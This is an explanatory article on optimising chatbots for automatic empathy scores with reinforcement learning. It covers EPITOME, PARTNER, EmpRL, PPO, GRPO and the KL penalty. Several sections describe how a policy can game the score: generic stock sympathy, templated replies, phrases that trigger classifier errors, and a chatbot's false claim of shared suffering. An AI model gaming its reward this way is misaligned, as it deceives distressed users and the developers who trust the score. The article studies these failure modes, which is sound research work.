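# Optimising a language model for an empathy score with reinforcement learning, and the risk of gaming the score

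## What it means to train a language model on an empathy score

An empathy score is an automatic numerical rating of how much empathy a written reply or a whole conversation shows. Researchers use these scores to train chatbots by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that received higher scores. They hope the chatbot will respond better to people in distress, but the score can rise without the replies improving, because any score a computer can calculate is a proxy for what a distressed person wants from a reply.

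In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) present EPITOME, a scheme for grading the empathy in written peer support that they drew up with clinical psychologists. They explain it using three replies to somebody who writes on an online support forum, "I am about to have an anxiety attack." One stranger answers "Everything will be fine," another answers "This must be terrifying," and a third answers "Try talking to friends."

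EPITOME rates a reply on three components: emotional reactions, which express warmth or concern; interpretations, which show an understanding of what the person feels or is going through; and explorations, which ask about it. Each component scores 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is weak and 2 if it is strong. *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) later used the sum, from 0 to 6, for training. On that scale, "Everything will be fine" scores 1, because it is a weak emotional reaction that hints at concern without naming it. "This must be terrifying" scores 2, because it is a strong interpretation that names the feeling. "Try talking to friends" scores 0. Adding "Are you feeling alone right now?", a strong exploration, to the second reply would raise its score to 4.

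*A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (2022) explains that psychologists usually divide empathy into two kinds. Affective (or emotional) empathy is one person's own emotional reaction to another's situation. Cognitive empathy is inferring what the other person thinks and feels. Emotional reactions express affective empathy, while interpretations and explorations express cognitive empathy. For example, "I feel really sad for you" is affective because the sadness is the helper's, whereas "This must be terrifying" is cognitive because the helper is inferring the terror of the person who wrote the message.

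Advice scores zero by design. Suggesting that this person talk to friends may well be very useful, but it doesn't show an understanding of how they feel. The score therefore measures only one part of a good reply.

All of this concerns expressed empathy, meaning the empathy shown in the words, whatever the writer feels. Perceived empathy is how understood the recipient feels. Sharma and colleagues say that the two may differ, and that they graded the words because asking people in crisis to rate their helpers is difficult and ethically risky. In 1981, the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard described empathy as a three-stage cycle that links the two: the helper resonates with the other person, the helper expresses that understanding, and the other person receives it. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bases a reward on these stages.

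How empathic a reply seems depends on more than its words. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* reviews work by Rubin and colleagues, who found across nine studies with 6,282 participants that identical AI-written replies seemed more empathic when participants believed a human had written them. It also matters who rates the reply. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), an experiment on support after verbal harassment, participants rated how heard they themselves felt, averaging 5.43 after a language model's reply and 4.15 after a human expert's. Most comparisons are less direct. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* pooled 13 studies and found a sizeable advantage for chatbots (0.87 standard deviations), but the ratings came from proxies who read the text rather than from patients.

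The training described below changes a chatbot's words. Whether the chatbot has any empathy behind them is a separate question, and users seem to treat it as one. Almost all the people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) regarded a chatbot's empathy as a simulation, but they did not dismiss it entirely for that reason.

### From a score to an update

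Reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for each reply the model writes during training. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a typical run at thousands or millions of batches. No panel of psychologists could grade that many replies, which is the practical reason for using an automatic score.

The model under training goes by the name of policy, because it amounts to a rule that gives every possible reply to a message some probability. Training repeats one cycle. The policy draws a reply according to its probabilities. A scorer returns a number, the reward. An update then adjusts the model's internal weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In symbols, with $x$ for the message, $y$ for the reply and $\theta$ for the weights of the policy $\pi_\theta$:

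$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. The advantage, $A$, measures how much better the reply scored than a baseline. Its sign and size determine whether to move along the gradient or against it, and how far. Raw scores would work on average, but they make training noisy, because a score of 1 would push up the probability of even the stock consolation, though less strongly than for better replies.

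The three algorithms in the empathy literature differ mostly in how they set the baseline. REINFORCE, the oldest, uses a simple one. For example, PARTNER, which Sharma and colleagues built in 2021 to rewrite forum replies, subtracts the average of the previous 100 rewards. If that average were 1, the advice would become less likely, "This must be terrifying" would become more likely, and the probability of the consolation would not change.

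Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a value model alongside the policy to predict, at each word, how much reward is still to come. PPO uses this prediction as the baseline, so credit can differ from word to word within one reply. It also limits the size of each step by clipping. With a limit of 20 per cent, once a word in a good reply has become 1.2 times as likely as it was when the policy generated the reply, making it even more likely does not improve the training objective until the policy generates new replies.

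Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the value model, which, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes, is typically as large as the policy itself. In its place GRPO draws several replies to the same message and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If the group were our three replies, with scores of 1, 2 and 0, the mean would be 1 and the standard deviation about 0.82. The advantages would be 0 for the consolation, +1.22 for the understanding reply and −1.22 for the advice. Each reply's advantage depends on the other replies in the group. If the policy had drawn the consolation and two pieces of advice, "Everything will be fine" would have been the best of the group, and the update would have made it more common.

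The choice of algorithm seems to matter far less than whether the model is trained at all. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with both PPO and GRPO, and tested it on simulated people in distress. The untrained model scored 13.3 out of 100. When the trained model wrote out its thoughts before replying, it scored higher with PPO (79.2) than with GRPO (72.0). When it replied directly, it scored higher with GRPO (68.3) than with PPO (61.7).

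### The KL penalty

Most of these systems also deduct something from the reward for straying. Before training starts, the developer freezes a copy of the model as a reference. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and the quantity that training raises is

$$r_{\text{score}} - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

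where $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, who trained with PPO, give the usual reason: a policy that wanders too far from a fluent model may produce incoherent replies.

Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows that the best possible policy under this objective gives each reply its probability under the reference model multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model produces our three replies with probabilities of 60, 10 and 30 per cent, and once in a million times produces a garbled reply to which a faulty scorer gives full marks.

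| Reply | Score | Reference model | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Everything will be fine" | 1 | 60% | 61% | under 0.01% |
| "This must be terrifying" | 2 | 10% | 28% | 0.02% |
| "Try talking to friends" | 0 | 30% | 11% | under 0.01% |
| Garbled, wrongly scored | 6 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

With a strong penalty, the understanding reply nearly triples its share and the scorer's mistake hardly matters, but with a weak one, the reply that the scorer mistakenly overrates dominates. This overstates the danger in one respect, since a short training run might never sample a one-in-a-million reply, in which case its high score would have no effect. Even so, the penalty clearly limits the effect of scoring mistakes as well as keeping the replies grammatical.

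Lambert reports that several prominent 2026 recipes for training agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty. He adds that rewards a program can verify, such as a correct answer in mathematics, are much less prone to over-optimisation. A program cannot verify empathy in this way, and at least some empathy training has kept the penalty. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes a run with $\beta$ at 0.01, consistent with the small fixed values that Lambert calls modern practice.

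### Why not copy good replies?

An alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good human replies by making each next word in them more probable. The model learns from a fixed set of texts and never receives a grade for its own replies.

One difficulty is that Sharma and colleagues would have needed a large set of poor replies paired with better versions to train PARTNER this way, which would have taken many hours of clinicians' time. They obtained 180 pairs from six graduate students in clinical psychology and kept them for evaluation. A scorer can grade as many replies as the policy produces, though people still have to label the examples used to train it.

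The other problem with imitation is that empathy depends on the whole reply and what it responds to, but imitation scores the model word by word against one reply. No word in "This must be terrifying" is empathic alone, and the same sentence would be bizarre in response to news of a promotion. Word-by-word scoring also counts a different but equally kind answer as an error. Reinforcement learning can instead reward a complete reply, as the system of Ma and colleagues does with its empathy reward. RLVER, by Wang and colleagues, uses a simulated user's mood at the end of a conversation of up to ten turns as a single reward for the whole exchange.

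Developers also argue that imitation teaches a model the style of empathy without the substance. *Kardia-R1* (2025) says it produces "stylistic alignment" but little ability to adapt. In *PERM*, Wang and colleagues trained the same model in several ways and tested each version on EQ-Bench3, an emotional intelligence benchmark scored out of 100. The original model scored 60.1. The version trained to imitate human replies scored 38.2, the version trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini's replies scored 58.8, and the version trained with reinforcement learning on their own reward scored 66.6.

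I would not — nor should anyone — read that as a clean win for the method.

Language models supplied both the benchmark scores and the training reward, so part of the gain may come from scoring tendencies the two judges share. Wang and colleagues describe the human replies as noisy, so the collapse to 38.2 partly reflects the quality of the data. Whether reinforcement learning helped also depended on the choice of reward, since the model trained on PARTNER's older classifier reward finished at 59.7, slightly below where it started.

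PERM cites Chu and colleagues (2025) for the claim that reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation. In their most dramatic result, as reported by Lambert, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent after a change of rules, while imitation cut it to 1.3 per cent. The task was visual navigation, where an answer is right or wrong, so applying the result to consolation is a guess, though a reasonable one.

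### The score as a proxy

A developer wants people in distress to feel understood, and preferably to be better off for it, but training raises a score that only stands in for that aim, known as a proxy reward. EPITOME uses trained crowdworkers' judgements of the words in place of the recipient's feelings, and then replaces the crowdworkers with a classifier that matches their judgements about 80 per cent of the time. Other scores make other substitutions. Lambert holds that the reward in this kind of training is at best correlated with how well a chatbot serves its users.

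Over-optimisation is continuing to train a model on a proxy after the quality the proxy stands for has stopped improving. Gaming, also called reward hacking, is getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring, whether or not the model has anything like intent.

The simplest way to game an empathy score is to use stock phrases. Sharma and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a system could appear to solve their task by turning every reply into "That must have been really hard for you", so they added a separate reward for replies that fit the particular message. The RLVER models that replied without a thinking step also drifted towards stock phrases, such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone". Human raters only partly protect against this, because a rater who sees one reply at a time cannot tell that the model would give thousands of other people much the same one. In *AI generates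 well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters gave three language models between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy and gave people with a psychology background 3.71, although the models' replies followed a template.

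## What an automatic empathy score measures

Most automatic empathy scores come from either a classifier, trained to reproduce the labels people gave to example replies, or a judge, a general-purpose language model that grades replies against written instructions. EPITOME comes with a classifier, but its three questions also appear in the instructions for several judges, so its definitions matter for both kinds of score.

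### The labels behind EPITOME

Sharma and colleagues adapted scales that psychologists use for face-to-face therapy to single written replies, where a rater can't hear tone of voice. Strong replies differ from weak ones mostly in being more explicit. "I understand how you feel" is a weak interpretation because it claims an understanding without showing any, and "What happened?" is a weak exploration because it would fit almost any message. A reply can also earn the full 2 points for interpretation if the writer describes a similar experience, such as having anxiety attacks too. Replies that are abusive or that offer only facts or advice score 0.

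Eight freelancers from the hiring site Upwork labelled the replies. Candidates practised on ten examples, discussed the instructions with the researchers by phone and then labelled 20 replies, which the researchers checked by hand. Two candidates did not continue after this stage. The researchers gave the others more feedback and spot-checked each person's work at least twice. For every label, the freelancers also highlighted the words that justified it.

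Pairs of annotators reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Earlier researchers rating empathy in face-to-face therapy reached about 0.60.

The finished collection holds 10,143 pairs of a message and a reply: 7,062 from TalkLife, a peer-support network, and 3,081 from 55 mental health forums on Reddit. Researchers have to ask TalkLife for the larger part. The Reddit part is public, and it is very uneven:

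| Component | None | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 2,034 | 899 | 148 |
| Interpretations | 1,645 | 115 | 1,321 |
| Explorations | 2,600 | 104 | 377 |

Ma and colleagues trained the classifiers behind their reward on this part. They count 3,084 pairs, 152 of them with a strong emotional reaction. They list 104 weak interpretations, but their rows for interpretations and explorations seem to be swapped, because the rest of the interpretations row (2,604 none, 376 strong) nearly matches the counts for explorations above. Their figure for weak interpretations is probably 114.

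By either count, when annotators found any interpretation, they rated it strong about 92 per cent of the time. A classifier therefore has very few weak examples from which to learn the difference between claiming to understand and showing it. The test set has even fewer examples of the rare levels, with roughly 35 strong emotional reactions, 25 weak interpretations and 20 weak explorations, so classifying a few replies differently would visibly change the results for those levels.

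The classifier uses two copies of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that turns text into numbers. One copy processes the message and the other the reply, another layer relates the two, and a final layer chooses 0, 1 or 2. Sharma and colleagues trained three of these classifiers, one per component. On Reddit they matched the annotators 79 per cent of the time for emotional reactions, 84 per cent for interpretations and 93 per cent for explorations. Answering "none" every time would have been right for about 66, 53 and 84 per cent of the Reddit pairs, so the explorations figure is much less impressive than it looks. On macro-F1, which gives rare levels the same weight as common ones, the classifiers scored 0.74, 0.63 and 0.73.

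Some of the classifier's mistakes follow a pattern. It sometimes missed a brief "Sorry to hear that!" in a reply full of instructions, labelled "You are not alone" as a strong interpretation, and labelled offers such as "Do you want to talk?" as explorations.

### Language models as judges

A language model judge doesn't need its own training set. The developer writes a prompt that explains what to look for, adds the conversation and a scale, and asks for a number. The amount of explanation matters because the word "empathy" is vague on its own. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* describes studies that never define the term and others that use it interchangeably with sympathy.

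*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful test of such judges. It used 50 conversations from each of four collections in which one party describes a problem and the other offers support. Each collection has its own rating questions, 21 in total, three of them from EPITOME. Three communication experts and three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) each gave 1,050 ratings, answering every question for the conversations in its collection. The study also included ratings from crowdworkers. The prompt told the model to act as an expert and included seven flawed exchanges, each with commentary and a better reply, and three examples with the experts' scores.

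The table shows some of the results as weighted kappas, which penalise large disagreements more than small ones. The last two columns compare Gemini and the crowdworkers with the median of the experts' three ratings.

| Question | Between experts | Gemini and experts | Crowdworkers and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPITOME: emotional reactions | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| EPITOME: interpretations | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
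| EPITOME: explorations | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Gemini seems to have done as well as an expert, but the comparison somewhat favours Gemini. The median of three ratings is steadier than any one expert's rating, so it is easier to agree with. The experts are also co-authors, and the prompt contains the team's own account of good listening. The result shows that a language model can apply the team's standards, but a developer still has to decide whether those standards are right.

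The experts' agreement of 0.29 on interpretations looks alarming, because replies such as "This must be terrifying" are scored under that heading. Kumar and colleagues attribute the low agreement to unclear definitions. However, one pair of experts reached 0.62 while the other two pairs stayed below 0.30, which suggests that one expert read the question differently. The experts had only a brief introduction and no joint practice, so the team regards its figures as a lower bound on agreement.

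Training raters does seem to help. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), psychology students, none of them clinicians, learned a coding scheme before rating 50 utterances from therapy for each component. A language model agreed with them best on interpretation, with an intraclass correlation of 0.75 (where 1 is perfect agreement), followed by exploration (0.73) and emotional reactions (0.60).

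The judges did worst on replies that dismiss the other person's feelings. None of the three models agreed with the experts above 0.17 on that question with either of two prompting styles. Newer judges may do better. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 rate nearly 9,000 replies for nine behaviours, deciding first whether each was present and then how strong it was. Both models agreed substantially with clinically trained raters. Dismissal was not among the nine behaviours, so the weakness that Kumar and colleagues found may remain.

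*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) distinguishes three aspects of a judge's agreement with people: whether it ranks replies as they do, whether it uses the scale as they do, and whether it is too lenient. For training, the ranking matters most. GRPO subtracts the average score of each group of replies, so a judge that gave every reply an extra point would leave the updates unchanged. If it gave extra points only to one style of reply, they would not cancel out, and the policy would learn that style.

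### Whether outsiders agree with the person addressed

All of these raters are reading other people's conversations. In one of the four collections, the people who had described their troubles also rated how understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen the reply made them feel. Kumar and colleagues found that the crowdworkers agreed with these people more (median kappa 0.33) than the experts did (0.11).

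That result is a problem for anyone who wants a judge to imitate experts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowdworkers may both give high marks out of politeness, which would raise their agreement without any shared insight. They are probably partly right, since the recipients mostly used the top three points of a seven-point scale. They don't report how closely Gemini's ratings matched the recipients'. Gemini's ratings were close to the experts' on these six questions and almost unrelated to the crowdworkers' (0.06 to 0.13), so I suspect it predicts how the recipient felt no better than the experts do.

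Outsiders also have trouble with the simpler task of telling what the person felt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* compared the emotions writers reported in their own posts with the labels other people and language models gave those posts.

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), third-party raters had kappas (agreement beyond chance) from 0 to 0.45, and language models did better than people on most emotions. In the customer-service chats of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), agreement between participants and observers was about 0.21 on a similar scale. Neither paper measures empathy, but a rater who misreads a person's feeling can hardly judge whether a reply shows understanding of it.

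*Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion to Kumar and colleagues about whom to ask. It uses lay annotators, on the grounds that patients and clinicians often disagree about how empathic the clinician was. It employed only two, so the labels may depend heavily on their individual tastes.

### From a high score to more empathy

Suppose training raises a chatbot's average EPITOME score from 2 to 4. To conclude that its replies now show more empathy, a developer has to assume that:

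1. the wording of a reply carries its empathy;
2. annotators recognise the empathy in the wording;
3. the classifier reproduces the annotators' labels;
4. more of each component is better;
5. all of this holds for replies unlike the training data.

A score based on wording leaves things out, including who the reader believes wrote the reply. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) also describes a "silent empathy" effect, in which people feel empathy but fail to express it. A text-based score would underestimate their empathy. But training compares replies from the same chatbot, so only the words vary. Participants in that research also reliably judged replies that followed the norms of empathic communication to be more expressive of empathy. Wording therefore seems a reasonable basis for ranking one chatbot's replies,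 but a poor one for ranking a chatbot against a person.

Crowdworkers rated empathy more generously than experts did. In the EPITOME conversations that Kumar and colleagues re-rated, crowdworkers had found a strong interpretation in 50 per cent and the experts in only 20 per cent. When one reply asked whether the person had anyone they could reach out to, the crowdworker called it a strong exploration, but the experts called it weak because it left the person to find their own support. Each EPITOME conversation has a single annotator, so there is no second rating to correct such a label. However, the experts disagreed among themselves about interpretations, and recipients in the other collection gave ratings closer to the crowdworkers'. Labels for explorations are more reliable, because a question is easy to spot.

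The classifier can match most of the labels without understanding the exchange. When Sharma and colleagues removed the distressed person's message and left only the reply, accuracy on Reddit fell by less than one percentage point for every component, although macro-F1 for explorations fell by eight points. *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context* (Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that never uses the message and only checks how closely each sentence of the reply resembles phrases that annotators had highlighted. It was more accurate than EPITOME's classifier on all three components, though its macro-F1 was clearly lower on two of them.

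Researchers inserted stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "What happened?" into replies from 1,000 casual chats and 1,000 technical-support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, where the phrases mostly made no sense. EPITOME's classifier detected an emotional reaction in over 99 per cent of the altered replies and an exploration in at least 97 per cent. When the inserted phrase was "I feel the same way", it detected an interpretation about 99 per cent of the time.

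A classifier that scores a reply without the message it answers is still usable on mental health forums, because nearly everyone who posts there is having a hard time and "I'm sorry" nearly always fits. But it can't detect when a policy starts to produce sympathy where none is called for. A judge that processes both texts at least has the information needed to detect this.

Adding up the components assumes that a point of warmth, a point of understanding and a point of curiosity are worth the same, and that none of them can be overdone. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems*, surveyed 21 systems and criticised the reliance on a single score for something as multidimensional as empathy. The TalkLife data support this criticism. Strongly empathic replies drew 45 per cent more likes than replies without empathy, but strong explorations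 drew 44 per cent fewer likes and 47 per cent more replies than no exploration, so people may well dislike being questioned and still answer.

There is a decent case for increasing empathy when scores are low. The average TalkLife reply scored only 1.09 out of 6, and people were 79 per cent more likely to follow a supporter after a reply that scored at least 1 than after one that scored 0. These findings are correlational and provide little evidence about the effect of going from 4 to 6. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), which had Gemini grade 237 conversations with exercise-coaching chatbots, concludes that users may struggle to tell levels of empathy apart but still benefit from more of it. Ma and colleagues avoid assuming that more empathy is always better by rewarding replies that match the empathy level of a human reply instead of the highest level.

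The assumption about unfamiliar replies is the weakest of the five. EPITOME's labels describe what untrained people write to one another, and language models write differently. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* identifies one sequence of tactics, such as validating feelings and paraphrasing, that fits 83 to 90 per cent of the models' replies, while human replies vary more. Some labels are also appropriate only if the writer is human. "I also have anxiety attacks" gets 2 points, which a fellow sufferer deserves, but the statement is false when a chatbot makes it.

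Experiments on transfer give little reassurance that an empathy scorer will work on new text. In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) trained models on one empathy task and then on another, for every pairing of 18 tasks. Tasks whose labels name specific behaviours helped more often and did less harm than tasks with broader ratings. They count EPITOME's ratings among the broader ones. These experiments test whether training on one task helps when a model is then trained on another, which is a little different from using an old classifier on new text. The practical answer is to have people label a sample of the policy's replies during training and check whether the scorer still agrees with them.

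### Three replies that strain the score

"That must have been really hard for you" earns 2 points as a strong interpretation because it names an inferred experience. The experts in the study by Kumar and colleagues would probably score it lower, since they rated "Being alone is difficult" as a weak interpretation even though it mentions the person's situation. The public data contain only 115 weak interpretations, so the classifier is unlikely to learn the distinction. The judge's prompt may not help either, since it recommends "That sounds really tough" as a way to validate feelings. The first reply may comfort an individual reader, and 2 points may be fair. But a reply that picked up the details of what happened would also get 2 points for interpretation, so the policy earns no extra points for learning this harder skill.

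Suppose the person about to have an anxiety attack asks what to do and is told, "Sit down and breathe out slowly." They do it and are grateful. The reply scores 0 on EPITOME, one point below "Everything will be fine." That is defensible for a measure of empathy alone, but not when the score is the only reward, because training then favours the consolation over the advice. A judge can handle this case better, because the prompt from Kumar and colleagues counts unsolicited advice as a fault, and this person asked for advice.

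Warm replies that misread the situation are the most worrying. One person in the EPITOME data writes that their grandfather's death hasn't affected them and that they feel neither sad nor shocked. If the reply were "I'm so sorry, you must be heartbroken," a careful annotator would give it credit for warmth but none for understanding, since it contradicts what the person wrote. The classifier would probably give it 4 out of 6, judging by how it scored sympathy in the Ubuntu chats. A judge could catch the contradiction, but the reply also dismisses what the person said they felt, and all three models agreed least with the experts on whether a reply dismisses emotions.

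## An empathy classifier as the reward

Developers can turn a classifier's output into a reward in two ways. They can give higher rewards to replies that the classifier scores as more empathetic, or they can reward replies for matching a target level of empathy, usually that of a reply a person wrote to the same message. With a target level, both too much and too little empathy reduce the reward.

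Suppose a human helper answers the person who is about to have an anxiety attack with "This must be terrifying," which scores 2, all of it for interpretation. A reward for raising the level would encourage the policy to add "I'm so sorry" and "Are you feeling alone right now?", because each addition brings the total closer to 6. Both additions would lower the reward if it were for matching this helper. If the helper had written "Try talking to friends," which scores 0 on everything, a reward for matching would favour bare advice over any sign of understanding.

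Matching human replies only makes sense if they are worth copying. The average TalkLife reply has such a low empathy score that a policy matching those replies perfectly would show very little empathy.

### Raising the level

This approach started with PARTNER, which won the Best Paper Award at The Web Conference in 2021. Sharma and colleagues chose to edit peer supporters' replies because they expect software in this sensitive setting to assist human helpers rather than replace them. They also removed every post that matched a list of unsafe phrases, such as "commit suicide", so training left out many of the conversations where a bad reply could do the most harm.

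The policy is adapted from DialoGPT, a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations. It takes the distressed person's post and two consecutive sentences of the reply as input, then chooses where to make a change and what the new sentence will be. It can insert a sentence in any of three positions, replace either of the two sentences, or stop. Replacing a sentence with nothing deletes it. REINFORCE adjusts both choices using the same reward, so putting a good sentence in an awkward position lowers the reward for the sentence as well as for the position.

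In the paper's opening example, someone writes that they can't deal with part of their bipolar disorder, and a peer answers, "Don't worry! Try to relax. Anyone you can talk to?" In the improved version, instead of "Don't worry!", the peer first acknowledges that being manic is scary and says they are sorry about it, then gives the same advice to relax and asks the same question.

Before the reinforcement learning came a supervised stage, the warm start. It needed pairs of less and more empathic replies, which Sharma and colleagues made by working backwards: they took highly empathic replies, deleted an empathic sentence from each, and trained the model to put it back. Reinforcement learning then ran for 20,000 steps with 16 examples in each, using the reward

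$$r = 1.0\,r_e + 10\,r_f + 0.1\,r_c + 0.1\,r_m$$

- $r_e$ is the change in empathy, meaning the classifier's total for the edited reply minus its total for the original.
- $r_f$ is fluency, measured as 1 divided by the reply's perplexity. Perplexity shows how surprising a language model (here GPT-2) finds a text. A perplexity of 7 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones.
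- $r_c$ is coherence, the probability that the new sentence belongs with its neighbours, according to another classifier.
- $r_m$ is based on mutual information. It averages how predictable the reply is from the post and how predictable the post is from the reply, both as log probabilities. A stock phrase would fit almost any post, so the post is hard to guess from it and the reward is lower.

Subtracting the original reply's score gives stopping an empathy reward of zero, so an edit that makes a good reply worse earns less than leaving it alone. This seems to have worked, since PARTNER was the only system in the comparison that did not lower the scores of replies that were already highly empathic. The subtraction doesn't change which edit is best, because every possible edit starts from the same original.

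One point of empathy can offset a rise in perplexity from about 7.4 to about 28, even though the weight on fluency is ten times the weight on empathy, because the two terms have very different scales. This figure is calculated from the published weights and averages, not measured in an experiment. PARTNER's replies had an average perplexity of 7.36, which gives a fluency reward of 10 ÷ 7.36, or about 1.36. An edit that gains one point of empathy can lose one point of fluency reward and break even. That leaves a fluency reward of 0.36, which corresponds to a perplexity of 10 ÷ 0.36, or about 28.

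A gain of two empathy points would outweigh the entire fluency reward, however garbled the text. Coherence offers even less protection because it is a probability with a weight of 0.1, so it is worth at most a tenth of an empathy point. The mutual information term might still discourage garbled text, since such text is improbable given any post.

In practice the policy did not make that trade. The table compares the model after the warm start with the finished model. Distinct-2 measures diversity by dividing the number of different two-word sequences by the total number of words.

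| | Warm start only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Change in empathy score | 0.75 | 1.64 |
| Perplexity (lower is more fluent) | 7.19 | 7.36 |
| Diversity (distinct-2) | 0.424 | 0.381 |
| Similarity to expert rewritings (BLEU) | 0.128 | 0.139 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the gain in empathy with almost no loss of fluency. However, the classifier that supplied the reward also measured that gain. BLEU, in the last row, provides a check that doesn't depend on the classifier. It measures word overlap with the versions that clinical-psychology students wrote, and it rose by about 9 per cent. That is much smaller than the improvement in the empathy score, although word overlap is a crude measure and would miss a good edit that used different words.

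Diversity fell by about 10 per cent. Part of the fall could be an artefact of longer replies, which repeat more two-word sequences and so lower the measure automatically. But diversity would also fall if the policy were settling on phrases that reliably score well. The mutual information reward was meant to prevent this but did little. When Sharma and colleagues removed it, distinct-2 was 0.386, slightly higher than with it. Removing the coherence reward lowered measured coherence only from 0.303 to 0.301. However, the students preferred the full system's empathy to that of either reduced version about 55 per cent of the time, so the two rewards may have helped in ways the automatic measures did not capture.

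The rival systems show how much of the score a policy could get with generic replies. One of them, a model designed to change a text's style, answered two of the three posts in the published examples with "I'm sorry to hear that." Its distinct-2 was 0.0002, so it must have written nearly the same thing to everybody. Its gain on the classifier's score was still 0.97, more than PARTNER's after its warm start. But when people were asked which reply was more specific to the post, they chose PARTNER's over this model's about 90 per cent of the time.

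For these comparisons, six graduate students in clinical psychology looked at pairs of rewritten replies, 50 to 100 for each comparison, and picked which was more empathic, which was more fluent and which was more specific. They preferred PARTNER to every other system on empathy and specificity, but they preferred the expert rewritings to PARTNER's 80 to 90 per cent of the time on all three criteria.

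Most of PARTNER's wins against the experts were cases where it had added something empathic and the expert had left the reply alone. The students were asked which reply was more empathic, and an added sentence of sympathy gives a reply an obvious advantage on that question even if the original needed no change. These wins therefore don't necessarily show that PARTNER spotted opportunities the experts missed.

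One of the published examples shows PARTNER making a mistake. Someone writes that they overthink everything their friends say, ignore the praise, take the criticism personally and are sick of being so paranoid. PARTNER adds a sentence about how hard it is when "they are being like that to you", which blames the friends for a problem that the person attributed to their own reactions. The added sentence sounds warm and names a difficulty, so it could easily score well with a classifier that barely uses the original post.

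### Matching a human reply

Ma and colleagues' system, EmpRL, writes new replies instead of editing old ones. It uses EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of 24,850 conversations in which one person describes an emotional experience and another responds empathetically. Most topics are everyday ones, happy as well as sad, such as a childhood trip to an amusement park. The policy is T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters, which they first trained to imitate the human replies.

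Three classifiers, one for each EPITOME component, supply the reward. Each labels the human reply as showing none, weak or strong, and that label becomes the target. The classifier then processes the policy's reply to the same conversation and gives a probability to each of the three levels. Cross-entropy measures how far these probabilities are from the target. When the target is a single level, it is just the negative logarithm of the probability given to that level. The reward combines all three:

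$$R = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{3} \text{CE}_i\right) = p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that classifier $i$ gives to the target level. Suppose the classifiers give the target levels probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. The arithmetic is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, for a reward of 0.43. The reward can never exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only when the classifiers are certain of a match on every component.

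Because the reward multiplies the three probabilities, a single mismatch can lower it sharply. If the policy asked a question where the human had asked none, and the last probability dropped from 0.9 to 0.1, the reward would fall from 0.43 to about 0.05 even though the other two components matched as well as before. Under PARTNER's reward, the same question would probably have added a point or two.

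The formula also ignores the order of the levels. If the human reply shows weak warmth, the reward depends only on the probability of "weak", so a policy that shows strong warmth and one that shows none can be penalised equally. The target is also a classifier's prediction, as nobody labelled the human replies by hand. Some mistakes cancel out, since the same classifier scores both replies and will misread the same phrase in the same way. But the policy can then match the human's level by using a phrase that triggers the same mistake.

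Ma and colleagues trained the policy with PPO for 1,600 steps, with a KL penalty of 0.2 relative to the model already trained to imitate the human replies. They applied the penalty at every word but gave the empathy reward only once the reply was complete.

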